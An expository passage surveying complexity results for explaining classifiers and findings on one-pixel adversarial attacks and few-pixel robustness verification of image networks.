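The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The question "Does switching off pixel 300 change this image's label?" is in P because a forward pass is enough to answer it.

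NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is "Can we flip the label by changing at most ten pixels?" If the answer is yes, the evidence is a list of the changes, and one forward pass confirms that they flip the label. Finding those changes may take far longer than checking them.

For a question in coNP, every "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly. One example is "Do these 50 pixels fix the label, whatever the other 734 are?" A single counterexample proves that the answer is no. A "yes" covers 2^734 images, and there may be no short way to confirm it.

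Sigma-2 combines the two difficulties. One Sigma-2 question is whether any set of 50 pixels fixes the label, whatever values the other pixels take. Even if someone names the right 50 pixels, checking that they fix the label is itself a coNP problem.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting problems, such as "Of the 2^734 images that share these 50 pixels, how many get the label 1?"

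A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for it. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note in their survey of hardness results for explainable AI, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, that nobody has proved that P differs from NP, although most researchers believe it does. If the two were equal, coNP and Sigma-2 would equal P as well. Every claim below that one kind of model is harder than another therefore depends on a conjecture of this sort, but the claims that a problem is easy do not.

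### Four questions about three kinds of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard four questions are to answer for three kinds of model: generalised decision trees, linear classifiers and ReLU networks. In a generalised decision tree, branches may rejoin, but no path tests the same pixel twice. A ReLU network is a neural network whose units output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

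| Question | Generalised decision tree | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k pixels flip the label? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k pixels? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Sigma-2-complete |
| Is this given set of pixels a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
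| How many images that share these pixels get the label 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first three questions are harder to answer for ReLU networks than for either of the other models, which fits the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret. Barceló and colleagues suggest measuring interpretability by how hard such questions are to answer, but they don't claim that this is the right notion, since most definitions depend on what people can understand.

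The table doesn't rank trees and linear classifiers overall. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is easy for a linear classifier because its pixels have a fixed order of importance. Suppose an image has a margin of 1.2 and only five pixels can lower it, by 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If we sort the pixels by these amounts and fix the top two, the other three can lower the margin by at most 0.9, so the label can't change. Fixing one pixel isn't enough, because even if we fix the strongest, the other four can lower the margin by 1.4. So the smallest sufficient reason has two pixels.

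In a tree, the importance of one pixel depends on which branch the other pixels lead to. Dropping pixels one at a time, as described earlier, removes everything superfluous, but the remaining set may not be the smallest. Suppose a tree returns 1 if x1 is on, or if x2 and x3 are both on. If all three are on and we drop x1 first, we are left with x2 and x3 and can drop neither, although x1 alone would have been enough. To be sure of finding the smallest set, a program may have to compare exponentially many sets. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set is NP-complete by turning a known hard problem into a tree. In that problem, some points are connected by arrows, and we have to choose the fewest points such that every other point has an arrow coming from a chosen one.

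Counting, by contrast, is easier for a tree than for a linear classifier. Each leaf of a tree covers a known share of all images (1/32 if the path to it has five tests), so we can add up the shares of the leaves labelled 1. For a linear classifier, we have to count the combinations of pixels whose weights add up to at least some threshold. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks how many selections of items fit within a size limit.

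That result depends on weights with many digits. If every weight is a whole number from −100 to 100, a computer can go through the pixels one by one and record how many combinations produce each running total. With 784 pixels, there are at most 78,401 totals. Barceló and colleagues also showed that a fast method can always approximate the count for a linear classifier. For ReLU networks, counting stays #P-complete even with small whole-number weights, and under standard assumptions no such method exists. The two problems listed as #P-complete in the table therefore differ greatly in practice.

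### A graph problem inside a ReLU network

Barceló and colleagues proved the results for networks by building logical formulas out of ReLU units. When the inputs are 0 or 1, relu(1 − x) computes "not x" and relu(x1 + x2 − 1) computes "x1 and x2". These two also give "x1 or x2", which is the same as "not (not x1 and not x2)". With enough units, a network can therefore compute any logical formula.

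Their proof for the smallest flipping change uses vertex cover, a classic NP-complete problem. Given some points and lines between them, we have to choose the fewest points such that every line has at least one chosen end. Take four points A, B, C and D, with lines that form a square, and give each point a pixel. The pixels that are on form a vertex cover if this formula is true:

(A or B) and (B or C) and (C or D) and (D or A)

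For a formula of this shape, one hidden unit per line is enough:

- h1 = relu(1 − A − B)
- h2 = relu(1 − B − C)
- h3 = relu(1 − C − D)
- h4 = relu(1 − D − A)

Each unit outputs 1 if both ends of its line are off, and 0 otherwise. The network returns the label 1 if the four outputs sum to less than 1/2, and the label 0 otherwise. A blank image gets the label 0, because all four units output 1. Switching on A and C makes every unit output 0, which flips the label. No single pixel can do this, because each point touches only two of the four lines. The smallest change that flips the label is therefore also the smallest vertex cover.

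The same construction works for 784 points and thousands of lines. A program that could always find the smallest change that flips the classification quickly would also solve vertex cover quickly, and therefore every other problem in NP. The difficulty comes entirely from choosing among combinations of pixels, since the effect of a single change is easy to trace. In this network, for example, switching on pixel A turns off only h1 and h4.

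The encoding also explains the counting result. If a network computes a formula, counting the images labelled 1 means counting the ways to make the formula true, which is a standard #P-complete problem.

### From one pixel to many

If each pixel is either on or off, we can check whether flipping any single pixel changes the label of a given n-pixel image with only n forward passes. We flip one pixel at a time and run the model on each changed image. This holds for every model class and size, though each pass takes longer in a larger model.

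Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, prove the general version. For any model that runs in polynomial time, a computer can test every set of up to k of n pixels in about n^k runs of the model. Testing every set of exactly ten pixels in our 784-pixel image takes about 2.3 × 10^22 runs, or roughly 700 million years at a million runs per second.

For some problems, a cleverer method avoids this explosion. One method for vertex cover takes time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph, where k is the number of points allowed in the cover. For ten points, 2^k is only 1,024, and a bigger graph doesn't raise the exponent. Researchers call such problems fixed-parameter tractable, because the fast-growing part of the running time depends only on a parameter k that may be small in practice. They believe that some other NP-complete problems have no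 such method. Parameterised complexity classifies hard problems by whether one exists.

Barceló and colleagues used parameterised complexity classes to separate shallow networks from deep ones. The ordinary classes can't do this, because every hardness result in the table's last column holds even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. The parameterised classes form a hierarchy based on circuits of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Higher levels correspond to deeper circuits. For networks with 3t + 3 layers, they proved that finding a flipping change of at most k pixels is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. The problem is therefore no harder than level 10 for six-layer networks (t = 1) and at least as hard as level 11 for 36-layer networks (t = 11). If every level is strictly harder than the one below, which nobody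 has proved, the problem is strictly harder for 36 layers than for six.

This result gives theoretical support to the idea that depth makes changes harder to analyse. However, it covers only networks whose weights have few digits, and it doesn't show that networks with seven layers, or even 20, are harder to analyse than networks with six. It also compares the hardest networks of each depth, so a particular 36-layer network may be easier to analyse than a particular six-layer one.

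Ordyniak and colleagues applied the same finer standard to models that people can read. Finding the smallest flipping change is easy for a single tree. For a set or list of if-then rules, finding any flipping change is NP-hard, even if each rule has only a few conditions, because it can be hard to tell whether the rules give every image the same label. In a tree, we can look for a leaf with the other label, but in a rule list, the earlier rules may together cover every image that a later rule would apply to. The problem becomes manageable if there are few rules. For an ensemble of trees, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the trees are both few and small, but neither condition is enough alone.

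### Claims about every image

The difficulty of a question can change when we ask it about all images instead of one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) calls questions about one image local and questions about all images global. Checking whether changing pixel 300 flips the label of a given image takes one extra forward pass. Checking whether it flips the label of every possible image is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, though still easy for linear classifiers and trees.

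A designer is more likely to ask whether pixel 300 ever matters, meaning whether it can flip the label of any image. This is easy to answer for a single tree, but the related sensitivity question for tree ensembles is NP-hard. Bassan and colleagues proved that deciding whether a pixel ever matters is hard even for a linear classifier. A pixel's effect on a linear score is the same for every image, but whether the label changes also depends on how close the other pixels can bring the score to the threshold. Suppose the label is 1 when the weights of the lit pixels add up to at least 15. Pixel 300 has weight 1, and three other pixels have weights 4, 6 and 10. Pixel 300 matters only if the others can add up to exactly 14, which they do when only the pixels with weights 4 and 10 are on. With 783 other pixels and weights of many digits, deciding whether any combination has a total in such a narrow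 range is a version of subset sum, another NP-complete problem.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is not always harder when the question is global, meaning that the chosen pixels must fix the label for every image, whatever values those pixels take.

| Smallest sufficient reason | Generalised decision tree | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one image | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Sigma-2-complete |
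| For every image | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

For trees and ReLU networks, the global problem is easier than the local one because there is only one candidate set. It has to include every pixel that can flip the label of some image, and Bassan and colleagues proved that those pixels are enough. A single image, however, can have exponentially many sufficient reasons from which no pixel can be removed, and a program has to find the smallest.

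Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that the global set often includes nearly every input and so explains little. They relax the requirement, so that the fixed pixels need only preserve the label with some chosen probability, such as 95%. For a single image, fixing more pixels can then make the label less certain. Suppose a classifier returns 1 unless x1 is off and x2 is on, and the image has both pixels on. If we set both at random, the label is 1 with probability 3/4, but if we fix x2 at its actual value, the probability falls to 1/2. A program that removes pixels one at a time may therefore stop even though a smaller set would meet the requirement.

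When we average over many images, fixing another pixel never lowers the probability, and removing pixels one at a time works. If the average is over a fixed dataset, this method takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including large neural networks. The single-image version remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. A designer can use the averaged version to find which pixels matter across a dataset, but explaining why one particular image got its label still requires the single-image version.

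### Realistic images only

Changing pixels freely can produce images unlike anything in the training data, as with the masked photographs discussed earlier. One remedy is to consider only changes that leave the image realistic, using a second model to classify images as realistic or not. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved in *Hard to Explain* that this restriction can make an easy problem hard. Without this restriction, finding the smallest change that flips the output of a tree or a linear classifier takes polynomial time. When the second model is a ReLU network, the problem becomes NP-complete for both classifiers, and finding a smallest sufficient reason becomes Sigma-2-complete for both.

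For a linear classifier, adding even a linear judge makes finding the smallest flipping change NP-complete, because the change must push one weighted sum past its threshold while keeping a second sum on the right side of its threshold. If the classifier and the judge are both decision trees, the problem stays easy, because attaching a copy of one tree to each leaf of the other gives a single tree whose size is roughly the product of their sizes.

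This matters because judging realism is often harder than the classification itself. A small tree may tell a 0 from a 1, but recognising everything that is neither takes a much more flexible model. Single-pixel changes remain easy to check, since a computer can run both models on each of the n altered images.

### Finding circuits inside a network

Similar problems arise when we trace the route of a change through a network, with neurons in place of pixels. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to find or check several kinds of circuit in layered networks. One kind involves activation patching, which replaces an internal value with its value from another run.

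| Problem | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a small set of neurons that reproduces the output by itself | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that produces another run's output when patched with its values | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that removing up to k neurons from a chosen group never changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

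Removing one neuron and rerunning the network is as easy as flipping one pixel. As before, the difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations. Adolfi and colleagues found that the first three problems stay hard for shallow networks, and that under standard assumptions no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit even close to the smallest size. They also showed that finding a small sufficient reason among the input pixels is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Using a shallow network therefore does little to avoid these difficulties, despite the result that separates six layers from 36.

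An easier task is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works and needs that last neuron, but it may not need all the others. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal and proved that a computer can find one in polynomial time. They argue that an existing automatic method, which deletes a component whenever doing so has little effect on behaviour, is well suited to finding these circuits. That would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and may fail on inputs outside the test set.

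### Worst cases and trained networks

Hardness proofs for networks, like those for tree ensembles, concern only the worst case. The networks in these proofs encode graph problems and logical formulas, unlike networks trained for tasks such as classifying digits, which might be much easier to analyze. Barceló and colleagues and Amir and colleagues both list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work. Artelt and colleagues call for more study of average cases, and note that methods not guaranteed to find the smallest change often give useful explanations anyway. The satisfiability problem gives some reason for optimism. Deciding whether any setting of the variables makes a logical formula true is NP-complete, yet existing programs do it reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the NP-complete circuit problems can be translated into satisfiability and given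 to those programs.

They nevertheless defend worst-case analysis. Researchers know little about which special properties trained networks have, so it makes sense to start with results that assume none. Trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. That evidence is at most suggestive, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

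Accepting an imperfect answer doesn't always help either. Artelt and colleagues considered methods that score a change by how close it brings the output to a requested value and by how small the change is. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best. This holds for tree ensembles and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, when the inputs are on/off values. It is also a worst-case result, so it isn't enough by itself to settle the objection.

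The objection seems right about any particular trained network, and some verification programs finish in a reasonable time. But the theorems are a good reason not to expect one method that is both fast and exact for all networks. The objection also doesn't affect the easy results, because the n-pass test for single pixels works in the worst case too.

A designer can also build in the structure that makes a problem easier. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, studied neural additive models, which resemble Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model but use a small neural network to compute each term. If every term depends on one input, the number of calls to a verification program needed to find a smallest sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. They proved that allowing terms with several inputs makes the problem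 Sigma-2-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks, even if the number of inputs per term never exceeds some fixed limit. The proof doesn't establish that the problem is this hard when terms have at most two inputs.

They also found two ways to make the problem manageable again. One is to keep the interactions sparse, so that few terms share inputs. The other is to require a stricter kind of sufficient reason, which must hold even if a shared input takes a different worst-case value in each term. Any set of inputs that meets this stricter condition is also an ordinary sufficient reason, though it may be larger than necessary. Across nine benchmarks, these methods found much smaller sufficient reasons than standard methods did, often in less time. The models were also considerably more accurate than additive models without interactions.

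## Experiments that change pixels in image networks

Researchers study networks trained on photographs directly, because proofs about the hardest possible networks don't tell us how these respond when a few pixels change. They either search for a change that flips the label or try to prove that none exists. Searches have found single-pixel changes that flip the labels of many images, mostly in older networks. Proofs need far more computation, but for small networks a program can now often show within minutes that no change to any five pixels of an image would flip its label.

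### Counting the possible changes

A computer that runs the classifier a million times per second could try all 199,920 single-pixel changes to a 28-by-28 greyscale image in a fifth of a second.

A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, which allow 16,777,216 colours. CIFAR-10 images have 32 by 32 pixels, so there are 1,024 × 16,777,215, or about 17 billion, ways to change one pixel. At the same rate, trying them all would take almost five hours for one image and more than five years for the 10,000 images in the standard test set.

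If several pixels may change, we also have to consider every way of choosing them.

| Pixels that may change | Ways to choose them in a 28-by-28 image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 2 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 80 million |
| 4 | 15.6 billion |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion |
| 6 | 316 trillion |

Each set of five greyscale pixels also has about a trillion combinations of new values. The values are easier to handle, because a program can reason about a pixel's whole range from black to white at once. Proofs are slow because there are so many ways to choose the pixels.

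### The one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes the best-known search for single-pixel changes. The abstract of the later version reports success rates of 68.36% on CIFAR-10 and 16.04% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The figures differ between versions of the paper.

The search method, differential evolution, describes each candidate change by five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. It starts with 400 random candidates. In each round it combines existing candidates to make 400 new ones, and a new candidate replaces an old one if it pushes the network's output further in the wrong direction. The search stops after at most 100 rounds. It needs only the probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, so it works without knowledge of the network's internals. Jin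 and Chen later ran a similar search on decision trees.

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 500 images for each. They did this with two sets of test images, and on one set they also tried random pixels and colours for comparison.

| Network | Labels flipped, altered test set | Same set, random changes | Labels flipped, original test set |
|---|---|---|---|
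| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The altered test set came from the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. Some of the set's 300,000 images are rotated, clipped, blurred or speckled with bad pixels. Su and colleagues included images from this set that the networks already got wrong. With the original test set, they used only images that the network classified correctly, and they slightly modified two of the networks. We can't attribute the lower rates to any one of these differences. But the last column is the better guide to how often one pixel can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The 68.36% in the abstract is the average of the first column.

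Random changes did surprisingly well against two of the networks, which suggests that pixels able to flip the label were common in the altered images. They were much less effective against VGG16, so the guided search mattered more there. Allowing three pixels to change raised the success rate on the all-convolutional network from 68.7% to 86.5%. Some labels were much easier to reach than others. The search changed "cat" to "dog" far more often than to "automobile", although it could change the label of one dog picture to each of the nine others.

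Su and colleagues tested 150 ImageNet images, resized to 227 by 227 pixels, on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. One-pixel changes had a success rate of 16.04%. They used the same search effort as for CIFAR-10, although each image had 50 times as many pixels. The lower rate could mean that one pixel matters less in a larger image, or that the search missed more of the changes that would have worked.

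The successful one-pixel changes were large. On the CIFAR-10 networks, they moved each colour value by an average of 123 to 145 steps out of 255. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples as many tiny changes that add up, and Su and colleagues suggest that this explanation may not be necessary. The explanation can't account for a classification that flips when one pixel changes, because there is only one change to add. It may still be right about small changes spread over the whole image, which the one-pixel experiments didn't test.

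When changing one pixel flips the network's label for an image, this proves that the label depends on that pixel, but it doesn't show why the network is so sensitive there. A failed search doesn't prove that no single pixel could flip the label, because each of these searches tried at most about 40,000 of the 17 billion possible one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image, or about one in 400,000.

### Later one-pixel studies

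*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 32 studies that followed up or extended this work. Differential evolution remained the most common search method, but newer methods are much faster. One of them, RISOPA, runs up to 57 times as fast, though it needs partial access to the network's internals. Other studies moved beyond standard test images. In one, changing a single pixel in breast-tissue images changed the classification from "mitosis" (dividing cells) to "normal" with a reported success rate of 91%, while flips in the other direction were harder to find. Another tried the attack on traffic signs in the physical world and succeeded 25% of the time at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees.

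These percentages can't be ranked because, as Morshed and colleagues point out, the studies used different datasets, networks, search settings and definitions of success. The rates they list for differential evolution alone range from 42% to 71%. Most of the studies relied on small or narrow datasets, especially MNIST and CIFAR-10. Only four used highly diverse data, and only two published their complete code.

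Nearly all the experiments in the review used convolutional networks such as LeNet, VGG and ResNet. Almost none of the eligible studies reported standardised measurements for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let all the patches influence one another, or for the image-processing parts of models that handle both images and text. Morshed and colleagues warn against taking this lack of evidence as a sign that newer models are safer or more fragile. The one-pixel attack is therefore well established for these older networks, but these studies can't be used to estimate how often it would work on current image models.

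### How the effect of one pixel spreads

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. A filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. These sums form a new grid called a feature map. Each layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, which the next layer filters.

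A 3-by-3 filter covers a pixel at nine positions, so changing that pixel can alter nine numbers in each feature map of the first layer. Suppose the pixel's value rises by 40, and the filter has a weight of 0.5 in the middle and −0.1 everywhere else. One number in the feature map then rises by 20 and its eight neighbours fall by 4. The affected area grows to 5 by 5 in the next layer and 7 by 7 in the one after that. After 16 such layers, a change near the centre can reach every position in a 32-by-32 map. If the network shrinks its maps between layers, this takes fewer layers.

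The effect doesn't always travel that far. After each filter, many networks apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the number that rose by 20 was −30 before the change, it is now −10. The output is zero in both cases, so the change has no further effect through that position. Other positions may pass the change on or make it larger, depending on the weights.

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, measured this spread with what they call propagation maps. They run the network on the original image and on the altered one, and record all the feature maps. For each position in a layer, they subtract the altered value from the original value in every feature map, then keep the largest difference:

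map(position) = maximum over all filters of (original value − altered value)

A second version averages over the filters instead of taking the maximum. The formulas keep the sign of each difference, although the paper's abstract refers to absolute differences. If the differences are signed, the first version misses places where the change only raised values, and rises and falls can cancel out in the second.

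Vargas and Su applied the method to ResNet, a much deeper network than LeNet, using CIFAR-10 images. In a successful attack, the effect began as a small spot and spread through the layers until it strongly influenced more than a quarter of the last map. In some places the difference was close to the largest value the layer produced for the original image.

The effect of the changed pixels varied among failed attacks. In a picture of a cat, it faded until it was almost invisible in the last layer. In a picture of a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack. The network's confidence in "horse" fell from 99% to 52%, but the label stayed the same. In a picture of an aeroplane, the effect also spread strongly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

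Of 1,000 attempts to flip the classification, 318 succeeded. The average size of the effect in each layer was about the same for successful and failed attempts, so a strong effect in the last layer doesn't guarantee a flip. A likely reason is that the final scores depend on the direction of the differences as well as their size. For example, a large disturbance that raises the scores for "horse" and "deer" equally leaves the margin between them unchanged. The main difference between the two groups was that successful changes tended to be nearer the centre of the image, where the object usually is, while failed ones were more spread out.

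Vargas and Su also tested how much the pixel's position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and found 2,934 flips for LeNet, a small early network, and 1,638 for ResNet. For each flip, they made the same change once at a random pixel and once at one of the eight pixels next to the original.

| Success rate | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original search | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
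| Same change at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The first row gives the share of all images, and the other two give the share of successful attacks that still worked after the move. Position matters, since a neighbouring pixel was about seven to ten times as likely to work as a random one. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields, the regions of the image that feed into a given unit, rather than single pixels. The result fits this conclusion, because neighbouring pixels share most of their receptive fields. But about two-thirds of the moves to a neighbouring pixel failed, so the exact position still matters, and the experiment didn't test any individual receptive field. Vargas and Su also suggest that one-pixel changes may work by disturbing the heat maps that show which pixels a network relies on, but they leave that for others to test.

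A propagation map accurately shows where two runs differ. It can rule out a route, because a part of the network with identical values in both runs can't have carried the effect. However, after several layers most parts differ, and the map doesn't show which of these differences flipped the label.

### Covering every choice of pixels

To prove that no pixel change alters the label, a program has to account for every choice of pixels and every new value. It can cover all the values at once by picking a set of pixels, letting each take any value from black to white, and keeping the others fixed. The resulting images form a box, and existing programs can often prove that a network gives every image in a box the same label. For single-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image, this reduces 17 billion changes to 1,024 boxes, one for each pixel.

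Using one box for each choice of five pixels in an MNIST image would take 2.4 trillion boxes. Calzone, a program from 2023, avoids this by using larger sets of pixels. If the label stays the same however 30 particular pixels change, it also stays the same when any five of those 30 change. The program therefore needs a covering, which is a collection of sets where every choice of five pixels lies inside at least one set.

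Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, illustrate the idea with seven points and seven sets of three. If we call the points A to G, the sets are:

ABC, ADF, AEG, BDG, BEF, CDE, CFG

Seven points form 21 pairs, and each pair appears in exactly one of the sets. For an image with seven pixels, seven proofs would therefore cover every two-pixel change.

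Larger sets mean fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail because it must also cover images in which all the set's pixels change at once. When a proof fails, Calzone splits the set into smaller ones that together cover the same choices of pixels, and tries again. If a set is reduced to the number of pixels allowed to change, Calzone uses a slower, exact method that either proves the set safe or finds a change that flips the label.

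Good coverings are hard to find for most image sizes. Calzone's coverings for five-pixel changes had on average more than eight times as many sets as the best known lower limit for coverings with equal-sized sets. Shapira and colleagues report that Calzone often failed to finish within five hours on such problems. Their program, CoVerD, starts with a very efficient covering of more points than the image has pixels, and deletes the extra points. If we delete A, B and C from the example above, the sets become DF, EG, DG, EF, DE, FG and an empty set, which still cover every pair of the four remaining points. Deleting points generally leaves sets of different sizes, which the proof program can handle.

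In one run, CoVerD had to check every four-pixel change to an MNIST image for a network with 1,000 neurons. It first tested random sets of pixels, and the proofs worked for 94% of sets of 34 pixels but only 66% of sets of 41. It chose a covering with 292,561 sets of about 34 pixels over one with 137,561 sets of about 41 because the larger sets would have needed more splitting. The whole proof took 659,326 checks and 23 minutes on eight graphics processors. At the same speed, checking all 15.6 billion choices of four pixels separately would have taken about a year.

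### Passing bounds through the network

Each check calculates a lower and an upper limit on the value of every unit in the network. If the lower limit on the margin between the current label and each rival is above zero, the label can't change. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) shows how to tighten these limits when only a few pixels may change.

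Their example has three inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a unit that computes 2·y1 − 3·y2 + 7·y3. For the input (−0.3, 0, 0.65), its value is 3.95. Changing y1 can lower this value by at most 1.4, y2 by 3, and y3 by 11.55. If all three inputs may change, the lowest possible value is −12. If only two may change, we subtract the two largest drops and get −10.6. The same calculation finds the smallest change that flips a linear classifier's decision.

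The next step applies the ReLU function, whose graph has a bend at zero. When a unit's value might be on either side of the bend, the program replaces the graph with two straight lines, one never above it and one never below it. Every unit in the following layers then has limits that are weighted sums of the original inputs, and the program can pick out the largest drops again. In the example, the aim is to prove that the network's output never falls below zero. The proof fails if all three inputs may change, because the lower limit is −1, but succeeds if only two may change, because the limit is then 0.05.

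The convex hull in the title is the smallest shape without dents that contains every permitted input. A weighted sum has the same lowest value over this shape as over the permitted inputs, so picking out the largest drops adds no error. The error comes from the straight lines and can build up from layer to layer, so a negative limit leaves open whether a flip exists.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured how much this matters by trying to prove, with a single calculation, that no one-pixel change could flip an image's label. They used the first 100 test images for each of eight networks, and the table below shows five of those networks. The column of safe images comes from Calzone.

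| Network | Neurons | Images classified correctly | Safe from every one-pixel change | Proved safe by a single calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 34,688 | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 70 | 61 | 0 |

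The single calculation was nearly enough for the fully connected network but useless for the last three, even though most of their images were safe. For those three, the program has to split the problem into sets of pixels even when only one pixel may change.

The fourth column shows that at most nine of the 70 images the CIFAR-10 network classified correctly, or 13%, had a pixel that could flip the label. With the one-pixel attack, Su and colleagues flipped 23% to 35% of images on their networks, and their search could only underestimate the true share. These are different networks, and the one in the table misclassified 30 of its 100 images before any pixel was changed. Still, the comparison shows that the share of images vulnerable to one pixel varies a great deal between networks trained for the same task.

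When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen built the tighter limits into CoVerD, it became between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

### From three pixels to six

CoVerD requires each set to contain all the changed pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. Its program, FocusBranch, can specify just one of the changed pixels and let the others be anywhere. For five-pixel changes to an MNIST image, this gives 784 subproblems of the form "pixel 300 changes, and so may any four others", which together cover all 2.4 trillion choices of five pixels.

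To find the lower limit for such a subproblem, the program takes the drop that pixel 300 can cause and adds the four largest drops among the other pixels. If pixel 300 is in a blank corner and has little influence, the total is smaller than the five largest drops combined, so the proof is more likely to succeed. A successful proof rules out every choice that includes pixel 300. If 700 of the 784 subproblems succeed, any change that flips the classification must lie entirely within the other 84 pixels. The program next names two pixels at a time and has to check only the 3,486 pairs among those 84.

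FocusBranch can also use coverings, and it tests a sample of subproblems to predict which approach will be faster for a given image. On one network, with five pixels allowed to change, it proved 61 of 70 images safe, compared with 49 when it could only specify pixels one by one and 56 when it could only use coverings.

The four programs differ in their tests and hardware, so the following table shows how far each one got and isn't a direct comparison.

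| Program | Networks tested | Most pixels changed | Time limit per image | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calzone (2023) | 8, with 1,000 to 34,688 neurons | 5 | Up to 5 hours | Often unfinished at five pixels |
| CoVerD (2024) | The same 8 | 6 | Up to 5 hours | On safe images, 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at four pixels and 5.1 times at five |
| CoVerD with convex-hull limits (2025) | The same 8 | 6 | 5 hours | 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast as CoVerD on its hardest tests |
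| FocusBranch (November 2026) | 13, with 384 to 34,688 neurons | 6 | 30 minutes, or 1 hour for the largest network | Proved 2,799 of 3,189 cases safe |

Deng and colleagues also ran the 2025 version of CoVerD under their shorter time limits, except on the CIFAR-10 network, for which they used CoVerD's published results. Before attempting any proofs, they set aside every image for which they already knew a flip, mostly from a separate search. We can therefore sort all the correctly classified images into three groups, counting an image once for each network that classified it correctly.

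| Pixels that may change | Correctly classified | Flip already known | Proved safe by FocusBranch | Remaining | Proved safe by the 2025 program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,076 | 122 | 952 | 2 | 950 |
| 4 | 1,058 | 209 | 839 | 10 | 782 |
| 5 | 1,058 | 318 | 641 | 99 | 375 |
| 6 | 1,058 | 412 | 367 | 279 | 131 |

At three and four pixels, searching and proving together settle almost every case. At six, more than a quarter of cases remain unsettled, and the searches have found flips for 39% of the images. FocusBranch's advantage over the older program is largest at five and six pixels. Part of this advantage comes from processing many subproblems at once on graphics processors, which the older program can't do. Successful five-pixel proofs took an average of 75 seconds for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones.

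Each proof shows that changing a given number of pixels in one image can't change the label that one network gives it. The proof covers every possible new value of those pixels, including values between the 256 levels that a camera records. Every other image in the test set needs its own proof, and so does the same image after someone retrains the network. The proof doesn't show that the label is correct.

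Designers who are willing to change how the classifier works can get a kind of guarantee that takes less computation. They can hide random parts of the image many times, classify each version and take a majority vote. A few altered pixels are visible in only some of the versions, so they can't overturn a large majority. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network's answer, and each classification takes many forward passes.

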